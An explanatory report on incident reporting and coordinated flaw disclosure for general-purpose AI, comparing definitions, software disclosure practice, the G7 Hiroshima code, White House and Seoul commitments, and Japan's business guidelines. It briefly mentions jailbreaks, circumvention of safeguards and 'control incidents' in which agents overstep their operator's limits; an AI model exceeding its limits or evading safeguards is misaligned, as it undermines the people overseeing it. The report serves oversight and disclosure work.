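# Incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure norms for developers of general-purpose AI

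## Background: flaws, incidents and coordinated disclosure

Incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure are the two main ways that makers of a technology learn from others that their product has failed or could fail. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, while a vulnerability disclosure describes a weakness, ideally before it harms anyone. Software companies have handled vulnerability reports for decades, but the practice is much newer for general-purpose AI, meaning models and products that can do many kinds of task, such as chat assistants and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Voluntary codes, most notably the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, recommend that developers of these systems adopt both incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure.

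### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, near miss, incident

The vocabulary comes partly from computer security and partly from safety engineering, and the two sets of terms overlap awkwardly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared reporting form for AI, defines *flaw*, the broadest term, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be unwritten, and a flaw need not have harmed anyone. Security professionals use *vulnerability*, which usually implies that someone could exploit the weakness, while safety engineers use *hazard* for conditions that may lead to an incident. *FLARE-AI* gives *vulnerability* and *hazard* the same definition and distinguishes them only by who uses them.

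An *incident* is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have done so but did not.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant runs on another company's model, answers questions about medicines and looks up orders. When two customers share a surname, it sometimes shows one of them the other's prescriptions.

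| Term | In the pharmacy |
| --- | --- |
| Flaw | The assistant confuses customers who have the same surname. This is a flaw from the first day, even if nobody has noticed it. |
| Vulnerability | A stranger could exploit the confusion on purpose to read other people's prescriptions. |
| Hazard | The assistant is live, has access to real prescriptions and confuses customers, so harm could plausibly follow. |
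| Near miss | The assistant drafts a reply that contains the wrong person's prescription, and a pharmacist who happens to glance at the screen stops it. |
| Incident | A customer reads that her neighbour takes an antidepressant. |

One defect can thus be a flaw, a vulnerability and a hazard at the same time, but not every flaw is a vulnerability. If the assistant quoted adult doses for small children, that would be a flaw and a serious hazard, but it is hard to see who would exploit it. Near misses and incidents, by contrast, are events that happen at a particular time and place.

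People who collect incident reports disagree about whether to count near misses as incidents. The most influential policy definition excludes them. It comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Injury to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss. The harm must have happened. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, and the paper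 puts near misses in that category.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that journalists, researchers and others submit, sets a different boundary for what counts as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. For an event to count as near harm, the system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard is built in. By the same test, the message the pharmacist caught on the screen counts as an incident, but it probably would not if a filter inside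 the assistant had caught it.

A weakness that nobody has yet encountered in practice falls outside even this wider definition. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a news story about altered street signs that could fool image-recognition software. It classifies the story as an *issue* because the "vulnerability has yet to be exploited".

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find this split across the field, with most policy definitions on the OECD's side. They also note that neither definition settles whether repeated failures are one incident or many, such as when the pharmacy's assistant confuses customers four hundred times in a week, or when the same model does it for ten pharmacies. Until the organizations collecting reports agree on this, incident counts from different sources are hard to compare. The choice of definition also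 affects what people can learn from the reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Some narrower terms serve specific purposes. Under EU law, for example, a "serious incident" triggers a duty to report. In October 2026, US agencies defined the term "control incident" for cases where agents overstep their operator's limits.

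### How software security handles a report

Someone who finds a vulnerability in a widely used program can warn its users by publishing it at once, but this also shows attackers where to look before a fix exists. Keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The security profession settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

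Coordinated disclosure begins when the finder of a weakness reports it privately to the vendor, the maker of the product, in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the problem is real and decides how urgent it is. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* advises vendors to presume that anyone who has taken the trouble to write means well. It describes the rest of the process as everyone involved repeatedly asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it.

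The vendor and the finder keep the vulnerability secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the vendor develops and tests a patch. The finder may confirm that the patch works. The next step is an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability and tells users what to do about it. The advisory often includes a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many products stay open to attack even after the advisory, until the people who run them install the patch.

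A case from October 2026 shows most of these steps. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with the help of an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the vulnerabilities. PHP's volunteers and staff led the fixes and the release, while companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the details became public. Two security firms found the same vulnerability within weeks, so attackers can too, which is why embargoes have to end.

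Embargoes are getting shorter. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, has given vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls that timeline "clearly insufficient" now that language models help attackers to find vulnerabilities and to identify the flaw a patch fixes almost as soon as the patch appears. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut, from 90 days to 30 for the more severe vulnerabilities that the company reports to others and to 45 for the rest.

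A finder and a vendor can often handle a disclosure themselves, but when they cannot, they may turn to a coordinator. The oldest coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988 and part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* quotes the tasks in its first charter, which include helping experts communicate and serving as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. Finders go to a coordinator when the vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree, when a vulnerability threatens major infrastructure, or when it affects too many vendors for one person to reach. The coordinator checks the report, contacts the vendors, works out interim advice, tries to keep everyone to a common disclosure date, and publishes its own advisory.

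Two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how vendors receive reports and publish information about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the steps in between, when the vendor processes the report and repairs the product. Both are about security vulnerabilities. 29147 addresses vendors who choose to practise disclosure, and is now due for revision. A companion document from the British standards body BSI extends the two standards to cases with several vendors.

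Governments have since turned parts of this custom into law. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt one. They also trace the systems that support disclosure, from the CVE catalogue in 1999 to the common lists of product names and weakness types and the severity score in the mid-2000s. The AI field has had much less time to build comparable systems.

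### Why AI flaws fit the practice badly

An ordinary software bug behaves the same way each time someone triggers it under the same conditions, but a language model may answer a question correctly nine times and dangerously the tenth. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is almost useless, and even thousands of missed messages may only call for new training data, but a simple recipe for getting past the filter every time is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. For failures that fall between these and routine mistakes, someone has to show how often they occur. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how frequently the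 bad ones appear for the relevant prompts, which software bug reports rarely need to do.

Many AI flaws also have nothing to do with security. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chat assistant that gives the wrong dose for a child damages none of them in the usual sense. Companies' disclosure policies also cover security vulnerabilities more often than other flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Vulnerabilities that the policies defined by a security goal were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) and 17% for hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact. Yet most of the public incidents that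 Piao and colleagues matched to these companies concerned content produced by AI systems.

Existing procedures could handle the pharmacy's leaked prescriptions. Piao and colleagues describe a view on which AI vulnerabilities are like any others, since it makes no difference whether a command that leaks private data went through a database or a language model. That seems right for the leak, but it does not help with the wrong dose, or with a complaint that a model treats one group of people worse than another. In such cases the reporter and the vendor may not agree that there is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of bias can rest on a skewed sample, and that a vendor can dismiss a sound report by citing statistics that nobody outside the company can check.

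The software industry has learned to coordinate dozens of vendors when a library they share is faulty. Deciding whom to tell about an AI flaw can be harder, because models may have the same flaw without sharing a component. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that flaws often carry over between models that developers trained on similar data or built in similar ways. These are known as transferable flaws. CERT/CC met an extreme case when it published a note on a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It had no vendor to notify, since the method's inventors could not repair other people's products and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

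Even where the companies are few and well known, a warning to one may not reach the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. A person who reports a transferable flaw to only one developer may therefore leave the others exposed, and attackers may learn from that developer's published fix what to try elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that a flaw in one model can also recur in dozens of services that run on the same technology.

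Fixing the flaw is probably the greatest difficulty. A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there are no faulty lines to change. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to make image-recognition models resist deliberately altered pictures. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. The paper also reports that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, but decided that it was not critical enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million for retraining. Developers can instead put a filter around a model, which is cheaper, but anyone who finds a request that the filter misses can still trigger the behaviour.

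Those examples are old, and some of Lohn and Hoffman's conclusions are dated. They expected attacks on machine learning to remain brittle outside the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the flaws that Longpre and colleagues describe as affecting many general-purpose systems at once. They also expected the burden of protection to shift from vendors to users. For a chat assistant that runs on the developer's own computers, the burden can instead shift toward the developer, who can update the system once for all users, with no patch for them to install. CERT/CC makes the same point about updating online services in general. It does not apply to models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

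But the advice to announce *mitigations*, which reduce a risk without removing it, still looks sound. Coordinated disclosure is designed for embargoes that end with a fix. For many AI flaws, the developer can only lower the failure rate, and has to agree with the finder on what rate is low enough to end the embargo. Meanwhile, embargoes on flaws in ordinary software are getting shorter.

### Who can see a failure

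In the pharmacy example, four parties each have different information about what happened. The *developer* is the company that trained the model, and the *deployer* is the pharmacy chain that offers it to customers. (In ordinary software security, "deployer" means whoever has to install the patch.) The *user* is the customer who typed the question. The neighbour is a *third party*, who never used the system. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

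The developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards surround it. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can scan conversations automatically and may notice the same failure across many customers' products. But it sees only the text of an answer, not what somebody did after reading it. Automatic scanning also misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If somebody has downloaded the model, the developer may see nothing of how they use it.

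The pharmacy chain knows what instructions it gave the assistant and which records it connected, and it receives the complaints. It can find a fault in its own customer database. If the fault is in the model, the chain cannot examine the model's internals, and it will not know that another pharmacy had the same problem last month.

A customer who reports a failure has the conversation and knows what came of it, but she probably cannot say which version of the model answered. By the time anyone investigates, the developer may have replaced that version, so that the failure no longer appears. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an app or another company's product. Of these details, most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

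Outside researchers are also third parties. They can run the same test on several companies' models, so they are well placed to notice a transferable flaw, but they cannot tell how often it has harmed anyone without the companies' logs. The neighbour has the least information. She may hear that someone knows about her prescription but never learn that an AI system was involved, in which case she won't report it.

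## What the international codes ask of developers

Developers depend on deployers, users and researchers to report failures that developers cannot see. In 2023, governments began asking developers to make such reporting easier. The request with the widest backing came from the G7, a forum of seven large democratic economies in which the EU also takes part.

### How the Hiroshima code came about

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan to work out common policy on generative AI. The United States was seeking promises from its own companies at the same time. In July the Biden administration published the first of these in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which also said the administration would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

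On 30 October 2023, the G7 issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and a longer document, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code). In an accompanying statement, G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code and promised to review and update both texts (G7, 2023). That December, ministers combined the two texts with an OECD background report and some joint projects in a larger package, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) describe in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

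Both documents have the same eleven headings, and the code has more detail under most of them. The Guiding Principles are for organisations "developing and using" the most advanced AI systems, while the code is only for those that develop them. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies can all endorse the code. The G7 did not define "most advanced", and Habuka and Socol de la Osa think it probably wanted to leave room for later systems. In the pharmacy example, the code is for the company that trained the model, if that company considers its model advanced enough. Only the Guiding Principles cover the pharmacy chain.

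*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have not signed on to the G7 code as they did to some national commitments. The code has no signature page, and a company can simply announce that it follows the code, as Anthropic does on its website.

### Action 2, clause by clause

Most of what the G7 asks about flaws and incidents is in Action 2, a heading and four sentences that use the word "appropriate" five times. The G7 asks developers to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment and, "where appropriate", incidents and patterns of misuse.

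Under the first sentence of Action 2 in the G7 code, developers "should" watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse once a system is in use, and take appropriate action. The same sentence tells organisations to use AI systems as intended, which is poorly suited to model developers. "Should" is the firmest verb in Action 2, and the G7 left developers to decide what to look for, how often, and how far to read customers' conversations to find it.

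The G7 also says organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" the discovery and reporting of problems by third parties and users. This wording is very soft, and a developer that considers setting up a reporting form and decides against it has arguably done everything it asks. But the wording covers "issues and vulnerabilities", including the wrong dose for a child, so a developer that took it seriously would have to accept more kinds of report than many of the company policies that Piao and colleagues examined accept.

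This sentence is also the only place where Action 2 differs from the matching principle. In the G7 principles it ends after "deployment", but the code adds "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incentivize the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" as examples of how to encourage reports. A bounty programme pays for each valid report, while a contest or prize usually rewards the best findings on a set challenge. The phrase matches one in the July White House text almost word for word, so the drafters probably took it from there. It adds practical advice but no obligation, because the rewards are examples of something developers are only encouraged to consider.

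The third sentence encourages organisations to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". On a literal reading, this covers incidents that somebody reported but not those that the developer's own monitoring caught. The G7 also did not define "incident", so a developer can choose whether to record, for example, a wrong prescription that a pharmacist noticed on the screen and stopped. The code doesn't specify what a record should contain or how long to keep it.

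The same sentence encourages developers to mitigate the risks and vulnerabilities they identify, "in collaboration with other stakeholders". Collaboration makes sense because the model's developer might train it to distinguish customers better or add a filter, but only the pharmacy chain can stop the assistant from opening other people's records. But under the first sentence, developers "should" act on what they find, which is firmer than encouragement, so a reader could fairly argue that mitigation falls under either wording.

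Finally, ways to report vulnerabilities "should be accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders", again where appropriate. This wording seems to imply that a reporting channel exists, although two sentences earlier the text only encourages developers to consider helping people report. It mentions vulnerabilities but not issues or incidents. Still, this clause matters most for the neighbour in the pharmacy example, who may have no account with anyone. A form that requires technical proof of a security hole would shut her out, and so might one available only in English.

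### What Action 4 adds about sharing

Action 2 covers the developer and the people who write to it. Under Action 4, which covers what organisations tell each other, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia.

Incidents appear in the heading of Action 4 but not in the text below it, which lists evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The list is open-ended, so it still covers incidents, but Action 4 gives no guidance on which ones to share or in what form. A lab could comply by sending its competitors a full account of every serious failure or by sending them a yearly summary of its test results.

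The corresponding principle has only the heading and the list. In the code, the G7 also asks developers to set up or join bodies that develop shared standards and practices for safety and security. Developers should work with others to report relevant information to the public, and share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". All this reporting should protect intellectual property, which could give developers a reason to leave out the details others need, such as which training method produced the flaw.

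Action 6, on security, also includes "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process", a line absent from the principles. The commitment does not include the qualifier "where appropriate". But the surrounding text is about protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), servers and data, so it is doubtful whether the process has to cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

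### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two other sets of promises contain matching provisions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the older set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House text is much firmer than the G7's on outside reports. The companies "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to including AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. They also promise to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The text contains nothing about keeping records of incidents or making the reporting channel usable for ordinary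 people.

The promises also covered few systems. Where the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to ones more powerful than any then on the market, and it names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the level they must exceed. Taken literally, the text did not require a company to offer bounties for flaws in the products it was already selling. Wang and colleagues explain that the White House changed the threshold for the September group to each company's own most advanced model.

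Wang and colleagues checked what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score for third-party reporting was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The average is somewhat harsh because the researchers gave one point for having a bounty, contest or prize and another for including AI systems in an existing programme, while the pledge joins these with "or". If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the pledge. The other eight had published no evidence that they did, which is still a poor result because the pledge works only if outsiders know about it.

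The companies intended their 2023 commitments to the White House to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not settle whose regulations would count. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' promises. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its transparency page, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark called the change a mistake and said Anthropic still followed the commitments. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes current US policy as a mix of interventions at particular companies, voluntary frameworks and executive actions. The 2023 commitments therefore remain promises to an administration that has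 left office, and the White House never created a way to check whether the companies kept them.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at an AI summit on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included companies from outside the G7, such as Samsung, Naver, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu. In the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a commitment to current best practices. Two of these are "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" and "to work toward information sharing". The commitments do not mention incidents either.

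The word "incentivize" is stronger than anything the G7 wrote about outside reports, though signatories can choose the incentive. The line is weakened by its placement in the agreement's opening paragraph, ahead of eight numbered commitments on assessing and limiting severe risks. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the first six commitments, but not about how they follow the best practices in the opening paragraph. A signatory can therefore keep the whole agreement without publishing how it treats outside reports.

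A UK government press release describes the Seoul commitments as building on the White House text and the Hiroshima code. The government keeps them on its website as guidance, and its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Companies still refer to them. In a July 2026 update, Anthropic cites them for its risk assessments and information sharing, but links its channels for outside reports to the Hiroshima code.

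Of the three, the Hiroshima code has the most active support. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 have all backed the process. The group of countries and regions supporting it grew from 49 members in May 2024 to 66 by March 2026. OECD (2026) announced a second version of the Reporting Framework, the questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The code itself seems to have changed less. The G7 called it a "living document", but CAIDP's timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no revised text.

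### From clauses to tasks

The G7 did not specify what would show that a developer had followed the code, but for most clauses it is fairly easy to think of evidence that would convince a sceptical outsider. The middle column below gives the strength of each clause's wording, and the right-hand column gives evidence that it would be reasonable to expect.

| Task | Wording | Evidence that the developer has done it |
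| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse after release (Action 2) | "should" | A named team, a list of the signals it looks for, and a log of what it found and did |
| Help users and third parties find and report problems (Action 2) | "encouraged to consider" | A public contact that accepts more than security flaws and answers a test report; the rules and payments of any bounty |
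| Open the channel to many kinds of people (Action 2) | "should", "where appropriate" | A form that someone without an account or technical training can complete; figures on who sends reports |
| Document reported incidents (Action 2) | "further encouraged" | A dated record of each incident, with the model version, the harm and the decision |
| Reduce the risks together with others (Action 2) | "should" in one sentence, "encouraged" in another | Failure rates before and after the change; messages to deployers that also had to act |
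| Share information about risks and incidents with other organisations (Action 4) | "work towards" | The dates and subjects of what the developer sent, and to whom |
| Inform the public and the authorities (Action 4) | "should"; for authorities, "as appropriate" | Published summaries of incidents; a list of the authorities that received them |
| Keep a process for managing vulnerabilities (Action 6) | "a commitment" | A written procedure, the dates of its reviews, and the time from report to remedy |

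Anyone can collect some of this evidence. The LessWrong post *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* describes looking up companies' reporting processes in February 2024 and sending them test reports to see whether anyone replied. A company would have ranked among the top five just by listing an email address and answering the messages it received.

Other evidence, such as membership in a forum, is easy to produce and proves little. All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues examined earned a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could credit only seven with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The table therefore lists what each company sent rather than which bodies it joined.

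Anthropic's transparency page lists a disclosure policy with a form for security vulnerabilities, bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne, an email address for safety issues and jailbreaks, and informal contact with researchers. A reader can confirm that these channels exist, but the list alone does not show how quickly anyone answers or what changes as a result. The incident records would show more, but developers have good reason to keep them private, since a record of the pharmacy's leak would contain somebody's prescription. For several rows of the table, the public would have to rely on summaries or on an auditor who can see the originals.

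### What the codes leave open

If the customer who saw her neighbour's prescription writes to the model's developer, none of the three texts sets a deadline for the developer to answer her or repair the flaw. Software security, by contrast, has a customary deadline of 90 days, which is getting shorter.

The codes also don't define severity levels. The G7 calls for measures "commensurate to the level of risk", but without a scale, one developer may treat a leaked prescription as an emergency and another may treat it as a routine complaint.

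A researcher who then tests the assistant to see how often it mixes people up has no protection. All three texts favour outside reports, but none contains a promise that the developer will not sue the researcher or close their account. Wang and colleagues link the low scores for third-party reporting to earlier research by Longpre and others, which found that company policies could discourage such testing because researchers feared legal reprisals.

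The code doesn't say whom to contact if the developer never replies. It mentions other organisations, relevant authorities and the public, but names no office to receive reports and no coordinator such as CERT/CC. The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines and a recipient for reports of serious incidents, but it applies only to the EU market.

The G7 had reasons not to name a single authority or legal deadline in its code, since either would have clashed with some member's system. When Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' approaches in 2024, the EU had passed a comprehensive AI law and Canada was drafting one, while the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom preferred lighter rules or rules for particular industries. The G7 expected members to apply the code in their own ways, and Japan has since put the principles into its guidelines for business.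 Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that a voluntary code can acquire force indirectly, because companies may refer to it in contracts and courts may consider it when they decide whether a company was careless.

The other reason is the speed of change. The White House text's list of powerful models was obsolete within a year or so. A severity scale written in October 2023 would have suited chat assistants but would probably have been little use for agents. Wang and colleagues also concede that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and apply a single approach across countries, without designing everything to minimise legal risk.

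Loose wording makes it very hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the critic Stein-Perlman says that even a bounty programme that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". According to the article, the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta did exclude jailbreaks. Assessing roughly the same promise, the LessWrong author, who was testing reporting channels, gave Nvidia a perfect score, while Wang and colleagues, who were looking for bounties, gave it zero. Within Wang's team, two people who independently scored the same evidence disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, and the researchers say ambiguous wording was a core reason.

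There was also nobody to settle such disputes. The first commitments the White House announced did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). CAIDP supports the Hiroshima process and has since urged G7 leaders to turn its principles into enforceable law.

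Habuka and Socol de la Osa are also sympathetic to the code but conclude that its lack of specificity limits its practical use. They would like the G7 to add a shared vocabulary, clear formats for sharing incidents, and ways for people harmed by AI systems to obtain redress. Wang and colleagues propose that each commitment state its goal and the evidence sufficient to show that a company has met it, with the finer details in an appendix. That seems a good answer to the worry about speed, because governments can revise an appendix without renegotiating the whole text.

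The reasons for flexibility apply to some of the gaps much better than to others. It is hard to fix a severity scale for systems that change every few months, or to choose one recipient for reports across seven legal systems. But a developer anywhere can acknowledge a report within a week and promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith or suspend their accounts. Neither commitment depends on which model it is selling, and the G7 could have asked for both in 2023.

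## How Japan's business guidelines apply the Hiroshima code

Japan chaired the G7 when its leaders agreed the Hiroshima code, and it has since written the code into advice for its own companies, the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) first issued the guidelines in April 2024 by merging three older sets of their own. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. MIC and METI call the guidelines "non-binding soft law" and leave each company to decide how much to do in proportion to its risks.

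The main text covers why companies should manage the risks of AI and what they should aim for. A separate appendix of more than 190 pages, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), covers how to do it, with practical advice and short invented cases. MIC presents these as examples and does not expect any company to do everything in the appendix.

The ministries address three kinds of business. Developers make AI systems, "AI providers" build them into a service, and "AI business users" use them at work. The last two are deployers. In the pharmacy example, the chain is a provider because it offers the assistant to its customers. The guidelines cover what businesses should do for people like the customer and her neighbour, but are not addressed to them.

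### Where the Hiroshima texts come in

Part 2.D of the main text contains the G7's principles in the December 2023 version for everyone who works with AI. It includes the eleven principles for developers and a twelfth that encourages everyone involved to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. MIC and METI now write that businesses involved with any AI system "should" follow the principles, whereas version 1.1 addressed only businesses involved with advanced AI. The change is limited because the principles still concern advanced systems and apply only "when and as relevant and appropriate". But a business that uses a supplier's model, such as a pharmacy chain, no longer has to work out whether the model counts as advanced before it reads Part 2.D.

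The code itself is in Part 3, which is for developers. Version 1.2 weakens the wording there from developers of advanced AI "should comply with" the code (遵守すべき) to it is "desirable" that they refer to it (参照することが望ましい). The change is marked in a Japanese edition, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026).

Developers are also businesses involved with AI, so the firmer "should" of Part 2.D still applies to them. Under the second principle, they should identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after release. The details that appear only in the code have lost force, including help for outsiders who report problems, records of reported incidents and channels that many kinds of people can use. Japan now encourages developers to refer to the code, which only encourages them to consider making outside reports easier. The ministries may simply have thought that "comply" was the wrong word for a voluntary code,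 but the effect is that Japan's wording on the principles, which apply even to a pharmacy chain that uses a developer's model, is firmer than its wording on the code for that developer.

Other changes between the versions had the opposite effect. In version 1.1, published on 28 March 2025, the ministries added that they expect developers of advanced AI who follow the code to take part in the OECD's Reporting Framework, which had begun operating a month earlier. Version 1.2 keeps that expectation. It also prints the code's own text in Part 3, where version 1.1 had only brief summaries. The old summaries of Action 2 in the main text mentioned monitoring, records and rewards for finders, but left out the code's statement that reporting channels should be accessible to a diverse set of people. Developers who read only the main text will now see that statement.

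### What is repeated and what is new

Appendix 3.C covers the Hiroshima code but gives almost no advice on applying it. In most of the chapters for developers and providers, MIC follows each item with specific methods and references. In 3.C, it gives only a Japanese translation of the code, a short note on the Reporting Framework and the framework's seven headings. For example, it translates the phrase "appropriate documentation of reported incidents" without explaining what it means.

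The translation, which MIC labels provisional, also shifts the meaning slightly. The G7's heading for Action 2 mentions "incidents and patterns of misuse". The Japanese is closer to "incidents and patterns that someone has exploited", which on its own would exclude an accident such as the prescription leak. This probably matters little, because the text below the heading lists incidents and misuse separately. In the last sentence, the G7's "should be accessible", referring to channels, becomes "must be" (なければならない), the strongest verb in the Japanese version of Action 2, although the document is voluntary.

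The practical additions are under principles that Japan wrote for all AI businesses, such as accountability and security, so a company that searches the guidelines only for the word "Hiroshima" would miss nearly all of them.

**Reporting channels.** Under accountability, MIC and METI ask businesses to give stakeholders a way to comment on "incorrect AI output and the like", where necessary. This is broader than the G7's sentence on accessible channels, which mentions only vulnerabilities, and it covers an assistant that gives the wrong dose for a child. The ministries also define stakeholders to include third parties whom AI affects indirectly, such as a neighbour who is affected by the wrong dose but never used the assistant.

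In the appendix, MIC suggests a website or an enquiry desk for such comments. It separately advises companies to set up a contact point for incidents, put a senior executive in charge and decide in advance who does what. In one of its invented cases, a fairly large company worries that its enquiry desk staff may not understand a technical message, which could make the company late to notice a serious incident. For the time being, it therefore passes the details of outside enquiries, as well as summaries, up to management.

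None of this advice includes a time limit for answering or anything specific for a researcher who tests a product uninvited. Part 3 and appendix 3.C repeat the G7's wording on bounties without adding to it.

MIC and METI, like the G7, don't set a period for keeping records. Instead, they ask businesses deciding what to log, how often and for how long to consider what they would need to find the cause of an accident, prevent another and prove who was liable. Developers should also keep records that would let them explain their own part in an unexpected incident.

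In the appendix, MIC recommends that developers keep track of model versions, a detail that people who report flaws can seldom supply. It also suggests that developers set up automatic logs of the inputs and outputs that most affect performance, so that a provider without technical staff can still monitor the system. In the pharmacy, such logs might show how many times the assistant had confused two customers before anyone complained.

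MIC also covers near misses, which Action 2 does not mention. It advises companies to review their risks after a serious near miss, and to make reporting easier for employees through anonymous systems and rewards. The pharmacist who stopped the wrong prescription would then have a reason to report the error. But these reports come from a company's own staff and stay inside the company.

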